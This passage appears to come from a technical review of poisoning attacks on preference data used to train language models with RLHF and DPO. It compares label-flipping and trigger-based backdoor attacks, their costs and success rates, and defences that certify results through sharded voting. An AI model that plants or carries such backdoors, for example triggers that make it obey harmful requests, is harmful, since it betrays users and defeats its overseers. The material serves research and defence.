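| Gemma2-2B | 100% | 91% | 42% | 8.3 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 100% | 95% | 54% | 8.0 | 4.5 | 1.3 |

They also certify that an attacker cannot produce a specified harmful response, which is easier than guaranteeing no change at all. An attacker who changed nine examples could not force the first harmful token on 26 to 55 per cent of prompts, depending on the model. When one attack had to work on a batch of 100 prompts at once, at least 92 per cent of the prompts stayed safe. That figure does not identify which prompts are safe, so it offers little reassurance about any single response.

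These budgets are tiny, because nine examples are only 0.006 per cent of a dataset of 160,800 pairs. The method gives no guarantee against an attack that reaches half the shards, so protecting against an annotator who labels 4,020 pairs would take more than 8,000 shards of about 20 pairs each. Ghitu and Wicker report a median guarantee against poisoning of about 0.5 per cent of the data, but that is for supervised fine-tuning on tool use, with 500 shards and no preference labels. They found supervised fine-tuning considerably more stable than DPO by their measures.

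A defender who knows who labelled each pair could get a much stronger guarantee from the same method. The certificate counts corrupted shards, so if all of an annotator's pairs went into one shard, a dishonest annotator would control only one vote, however many labels they flipped. With 40 annotators and two per shard, a certificate that tolerates nine corrupted shards would cover nine dishonest annotators. But annotators differ in taste, so the shards would probably disagree more often and the winning margins would be smaller. Ghitu and Wicker did not test this arrangement.

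The certificates apply to a group of models that each learn from a twentieth of the data, so they are not lower bounds on the cost of attacking an ordinary reward model or policy. They also concern individual outputs rather than a target reward. The same voting argument would work for reward models that vote on which of two responses is better, but would protect only the comparisons on which they largely agree.

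The certificates also assume a far worse case than the attacks that Ghitu and Wicker tried. They manipulated 10 per cent of the preference data with a published attack that makes a model mention a chosen name or topic. An attack of that size can reach every shard, so the certificate guarantees nothing. Even so, the attack succeeded in less than 6 per cent of cases against the group of models, compared with up to 49 per cent against a single model trained on all the data.

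## Attack costs measured on trained language models

Kusaka and colleagues also tested their labels, which require fewer flipped preferences, on three language models trained in full with DPO. This training does not reach an exact minimum of the loss, and it changes the models' features, so the experiment shows how well the labels work when the theory holds only approximately. Other researchers have measured how many false preferences it takes to change a model's behaviour, without calculating the minimum number. Several succeeded by altering between 0.3 and 5 per cent of the preference data.

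### Cheaper labels for longer answers

Kusaka and colleagues used RLHFPoison, the attack that teaches a model to write longer answers, to flip 5 per cent of the labels. They solved the linear programme for a smaller set of flips, using the features each model had before training. They trained each model separately on the clean labels, the RLHFPoison labels and the labels with fewer flips, running DPO for three epochs from the same checkpoint each time.

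The table shows the percentage by which answers to test prompts were longer than those of the model trained on clean labels. Figures after ± are standard errors. The last two columns show this increase divided by the percentage of labels flipped, which was 5 for the original attack and lower for the other.

| Dataset and model | Pairs per feature | Lengthening, original attack | Lengthening, cheaper attack | Flips saved | Per point flipped, original | Per point flipped, cheaper |
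|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 44 ± 1 | 40 ± 1 | 13.4% | 8.8 | 9.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7B | 18 | 29 ± 2 | 29 ± 1 | 10.6% | 5.8 | 6.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13B | 14 | 25 ± 1 | 37 ± 1 | 8.2% | 5.0 | 8.1 |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 55 ± 2 | 27 ± 2 | 30.4% | 11.0 | 7.8 |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7B | 39 | 108 ± 36 | 87 ± 5 | 29.8% | 21.6 | 24.8 |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13B | 31 | 163 ± 55 | 127 ± 15 | 20.0% | 32.6 | 31.8 |

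Kusaka and colleagues define the figures in the "flips saved" column as the flip rate of the attack that needs fewer flips, divided by 5 per cent, but the figures must be reductions in the flip rate. If they were ratios, that attack would have saved more flips on the smaller dataset, and the paper reports that it saved more on the larger one.

The reduction in flips grows steadily with the number of pairs per feature, as the theory predicts, but it is fixed before training begins. For Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF, the attack shrinks from 8,040 flips to about 5,600. Only the lengthening measured after training shows whether the smaller attack has the same effect.

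In that case, the attack used 30.4 per cent fewer flips but lost half its effect, so the effect per flip fell by about 29 per cent. The effect per flip barely changed for Llama-2-13B on HH-RLHF and rose in the other four cases. It rose most for Llama-2-13B on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the attack with fewer flips lengthened answers more than the original did. This also contradicts the theory, under which equivalent labels should produce the same reward model and therefore the same lengthening.

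The standard errors seem to measure only variation between test prompts, because Kusaka and colleagues don't mention repeating any training run. If so, they can't explain either discrepancy. A second run on the same labels might have given a noticeably different average length, so the discrepancies could come from chance in training or from changes in the features. For the two Llama models on HH-RLHF, even the variation between prompts is too large to tell whether the cheaper attack was weaker. The effect fell by 21 and 36 points, but the original attack's standard errors were 36 and 55, respectively.

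Effect per flip is also a fair comparison only if lengthening is proportional to the number of flips. If lengthening grew with the square root of that number, flipping fewer labels by any method would raise the effect per flip. The attack with fewer flips produced more lengthening than square-root growth would predict in only two of the six cases, the two Llama models on PKU-SafeRLHF. A better control would have been the original attack limited to the same number of flips.

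The length measure is sensitive to a few unusual prompts because Kusaka and colleagues computed the relative increase for each prompt and then averaged the results. They capped answers at 1,024 tokens, so if the clean model wrote 5 tokens and the attacked model reached the cap, that prompt would count as much as about 200 prompts on which the answer doubled in length. A few such prompts could explain why the standard error for Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF was 36 points for the original attack and only 5 for the lower-cost attack.

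Even if length were measured precisely, matching lengths would be weak evidence that training recovered the target reward, though a clear mismatch would be good evidence that it did not. Two reward functions can favour long answers equally and differ on everything else. A DPO policy defines a reward through its log-probabilities, so Kusaka and colleagues could have run a stricter test by comparing these rewards across the two attacks on held-out pairs, as they compared predicted probabilities on their synthetic data.

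### How much data other attacks altered

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) attacked a full RLHF pipeline built on LLaMA-7B, flipping preference labels to corrupt the reward model and then training the policy against it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Around the same time, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr added a secret trigger to prompts and reversed preferences so that the model would obey harmful requests whenever the trigger appeared. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) injected new preference pairs, without a trigger, to make a model mention a chosen company or group favourably or unfavourably.

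Later researchers tested more models and stages of training. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) flipped labels to make a reward model rank one chosen response above others. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) attacked 22 language models trained with DPO. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied attackers who can also corrupt supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage in which the model learns to imitate written answers. The most recent of these studies, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), tried to give models a negative attitude to AI.

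| Study | What the attacker altered | Share of preference data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Labels | 5% | After PPO, the average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Added pairs | 1–5% | Reward model chose the wanted text over the originally preferred response 80–95% of the time |
| Wu and colleagues | Labels | 0.3% | Reward model ranked the target response first in 100% of comparisons |
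| Wu and colleagues | Labels | 1%, 3%, 5% | After RLHF, the policy chose a target response in 93%, 93.5% and 99% of cases |
| Fu and colleagues | Prompts and responses | 3% | After DPO, triggered answers mentioned a chosen name more often, by 0.7 to 82 percentage points depending on the model |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Prompts and labels | 1.5%, 2% | After DPO, 92.8% and 100% of answers to triggered prompts were harmful |
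| Sanderson and colleagues | Prompts and labels | 5% | After PPO, almost no answers to triggered prompts were harmful |
| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | Responses | 10% | DPO models learned the false preference on nearly all altered pairs but only partly followed it in new answers |

Only two of the studies, by Wang and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, restricted the attacker to flipping labels, so the other rows don't measure attack cost as Kusaka and colleagues define it. An attacker who can write responses or mark prompts with a trigger isn't limited to the feature differences already in the dataset.

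The lowest figure in the table, 0.3 per cent, comes from a single training run on a dataset that suited the attack. It amounts to roughly 90 labels out of about 30,000 pairs. Wu and colleagues explain that the dataset contains many identical or similar responses to a limited set of prompts, so the attacker could flip many comparisons directly relevant to the target response. In simulated robot control, the same kind of attack needed far more labels. Flipping 10 per cent of the labels gave a success rate of about 90 per cent on one task and just over 50 per cent on two others.

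An annotator might not be able to flip those 90 labels, because the attacker chose them from the whole dataset. Wu and colleagues note that only 70 people labelled the roughly 330,000 pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, so four dishonest annotators could control nearly 6 per cent of the pairs. But if the four received a random 6 per cent, they would see only about five of any particular 90. In robot control and video games, but not language models, Wu and colleagues also tested attackers who could see and alter only part of the data. The attackers' success fell slowly as that part shrank.

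A reward model may also partly favour the attacker's text before any attack. Baumgärtner and colleagues used a language model to write the responses they injected. On the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, where people had written the original responses, a clean reward model already scored the attacker's text above the preferred response about 65 per cent of the time. Poisoning raised this to 90 per cent. On HH-RLHF, it raised the rate from 22 to 88 per cent. The final rates were similar, but the attack accounted for far more of the result on HH-RLHF.

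Fu and colleagues' results show that the same poisoning rate can have very different effects depending on the model and the target. At a 3 per cent rate, poisoning raised the share of Llama-2-7B's answers that mentioned a chosen name by 4 percentage points for one name and 96 for another. With Llama-3-8B, changing only the trigger could move the increase from 5 to 97 points. Larger models were not consistently safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average increase rose from 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 78 at 14 billion and then fell to 54 at 32 billion.

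The choice of training loss seemed to matter less. In another attack, Fu and colleagues tried to worsen one aspect of a model's answers, such as helpfulness. With Llama-2-7B, scores fell by an average of 30 points under DPO and 23 under IPO, the most resistant of the four alternatives they tried. In a similar attack on a different dataset, the average fall under DPO ranged from 13 to 33 points across the 22 models.

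Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share from 0.01 to 5 per cent and found that the logarithm of the effect was close to a linear function of that share. For one name and Qwen-1.5-14B, their fit is

$$\log f=153.99\,s-7.36,$$

where $f$ is the frequency of the name in the model's answers and $s$ is the poisoned share. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially change a model, but the equation implies the opposite for very small attacks. At a share of 0.1 per cent, $f$ rises only from about 0.064 to 0.074 per cent. The equation also fits poorly at higher shares. At 3 per cent it gives a frequency of 6.5 per cent, while their main results show an increase of 65 points.

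If an attack's effect does grow faster than the number of altered pairs, an attacker who flips fewer labels will get less effect per flip, whichever labels they choose. The smaller size of the attack, as well as a failure of the cheaper labels, might therefore have contributed to the drop for Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF.

### From the reward model to the policy

Corrupting a reward model and changing a policy have different attack costs, because reinforcement learning still has to find the responses that the corrupted model rewards. The cost calculation leaves out this search because it assumes that reinforcement learning reaches the exact optimal policy for the recovered reward. It also assumes that the reward is recovered exactly.

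Suppose the reference model produces a certain kind of response with probability $p$, and false labels raise the reward of every such response by $b$ relative to the others. If the rewards were otherwise equal, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of this kind of response by $e^{b/\tau}$. It would therefore produce such responses half the time once

$$b=\tau\log\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

With $\tau=0.1$ and $p$ equal to one in 100 million, a bonus of 1.84 is enough. But PPO learns from responses that the policy samples during training. If the policy samples 100,000 responses, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that none is of the rewarded kind, in which case training provides no direct evidence that such responses receive a higher reward.

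Sanderson and colleagues found that flipping 5 per cent of the preference pairs had almost no effect after PPO when the fine-tuning data were clean. Corrupting only the fine-tuning data also failed, because clean PPO removed the harmful behaviour. The two attacks together succeeded on the larger models, though not on the smallest. The main reason is probably that the corrupted fine-tuning data made harmful answers common enough for PPO to sample, and the flipped preferences then rewarded them. Sanderson and colleagues cite Rando and Tramèr's earlier work as further evidence that PPO is hard to poison.

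Baumgärtner and colleagues used best-of-N training, which shows the role of sampling more clearly. The language model writes 32 answers to each prompt and trains on the one the reward model scores highest. If 1 per cent of answers contain the wanted text and the reward model always scores them highest, about 27 per cent of the chosen answers will contain it. If only 0.01 per cent do, the share is about 0.3 per cent. One round of training was enough to double the frequency of wanted text in most of their experiments, and it usually rose further in later rounds. They had also put wanted answers into the fine-tuning data, which made such answers more likely to be sampled. Using separate data for the reward model and the language model reduced the attack's effect.

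A change that barely affects a reward model's accuracy can have a large effect on the policy once the policy can find the rewarded responses. Wang and colleagues compared RLHFPoison with flips chosen at random from pairs in which annotators had preferred the shorter answer. The random flips lowered the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer response only from 69.92 to 69.86 per cent, so a defender who checked only accuracy would have missed the attack. After PPO, the share of harmful answers nearly doubled, from 7.4 to 13.7 per cent. Accuracy measures how well the reward model ranks pairs in a test set, but the policy moves toward whatever scores highest, so errors on high-scoring responses matter most.

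Wu and colleagues report that their attack became somewhat less effective after RLHF, but their results don't show how much the extra stage reduced its success. In the reward model test, the target was the response the model had originally scored lowest. In the policy test, it was a response chosen at random, which may have been easier to promote. The policy results also start at 1 per cent of labels, so they don't show whether 0.3 per cent would have been enough to change the policy.

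DPO trains directly on the responses in the dataset, so it does not have to find rewarded responses. This may be why Sanderson and colleagues needed to alter only 2 per cent of the preference pairs to make every answer to a triggered prompt harmful. They needed only 1 per cent when they also altered 0.5 per cent of the refusals in the fine-tuning data, whereas altering 1.5 per cent of the preference pairs alone made 92.8 per cent of the answers harmful. Sanderson and colleagues treat these last two attacks as equal in size, but the percentages cannot be added because they have different bases, and 0.5 per cent of the 4,500 refusals is only about 23 examples.

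Even with DPO, a model can learn a false preference without acting on it, as the two models in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* did. The paper suggests that this happens because DPO trains the difference between two responses and does not directly raise the probability of the preferred one. For example, training might raise the preferred response's probability from one in a million to two in a million while lowering the rejected response's from one in a thousand to one in a million. The ratio between them would grow 2,000-fold, and with $\tau=0.1$ the model would predict the false label with a probability of 0.68, but it would still almost never write the preferred response.

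### Why changing a behaviour can cost less than reaching an exact target

None of these attackers needed one particular reward function. An attacker who wants longer answers can accept any reward function that produces them, so the attack cost is the lowest cost among those functions. Yang and colleagues similarly accept any policy within a tolerance of the target, but a goal such as longer answers allows a much larger set of policies because it doesn't limit what else changes.

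In the six-pair example with two features, the attack cost of reaching weights of exactly −0.377 and 0 is about 1.49. About half of that comes from changing the fourth label, the only one that affects the second feature. Now suppose the first feature is response length and the attacker only needs its weight to be −0.377 or lower. The second weight can then take whatever value fits the fourth pair, so the attacker can leave that pair's label almost unchanged, and the cost falls to about 0.73. A defender who calculated only the cost of the exact target would overestimate the cost of producing the behaviour by a factor of two.

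The minimum attack cost is usually harder to find for a behaviour than for an exact target. Even with frozen features, a behaviour allows many label-weighted feature sums, rather than the single sum allowed by an exact target. These sums generally form a curved region that linear constraints can't describe exactly. The defender would have to search over reward functions as well as labels.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a tighter goal can make label flips less effective in practice. RLHFPoison avoids the flips that would most damage the model's safety training, which makes the attack harder to notice. With this restriction, flipping 5 per cent of the labels added 23 tokens to the average answer, and 9.9 per cent of answers were harmful. Without it, the same number of flips added 53 tokens, and 16.7 per cent of answers were harmful. An exact target reward would restrict the attacker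 much further.

Kusaka and colleagues prove that adding features to a model can't lower the cost of an attack with a fixed target reward. Wu and colleagues' results on reward models for product recommendations seem to contradict this. A linear model needed 10 per cent of its labels flipped before the attack always succeeded, while a small neural network on the same text embeddings needed only 5 per cent. Part of the explanation is that the attacker had no fixed target reward and only wanted one product to outrank the others, which many reward functions would achieve. A more flexible model can often raise one item's score without changing its other predictions much, so it may need fewer flipped labels. The network also fitted its clean training labels perfectly, compared with 92.3 per cent for the linear model, which suggests that a few false labels could influence its scores for similar products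 more strongly.
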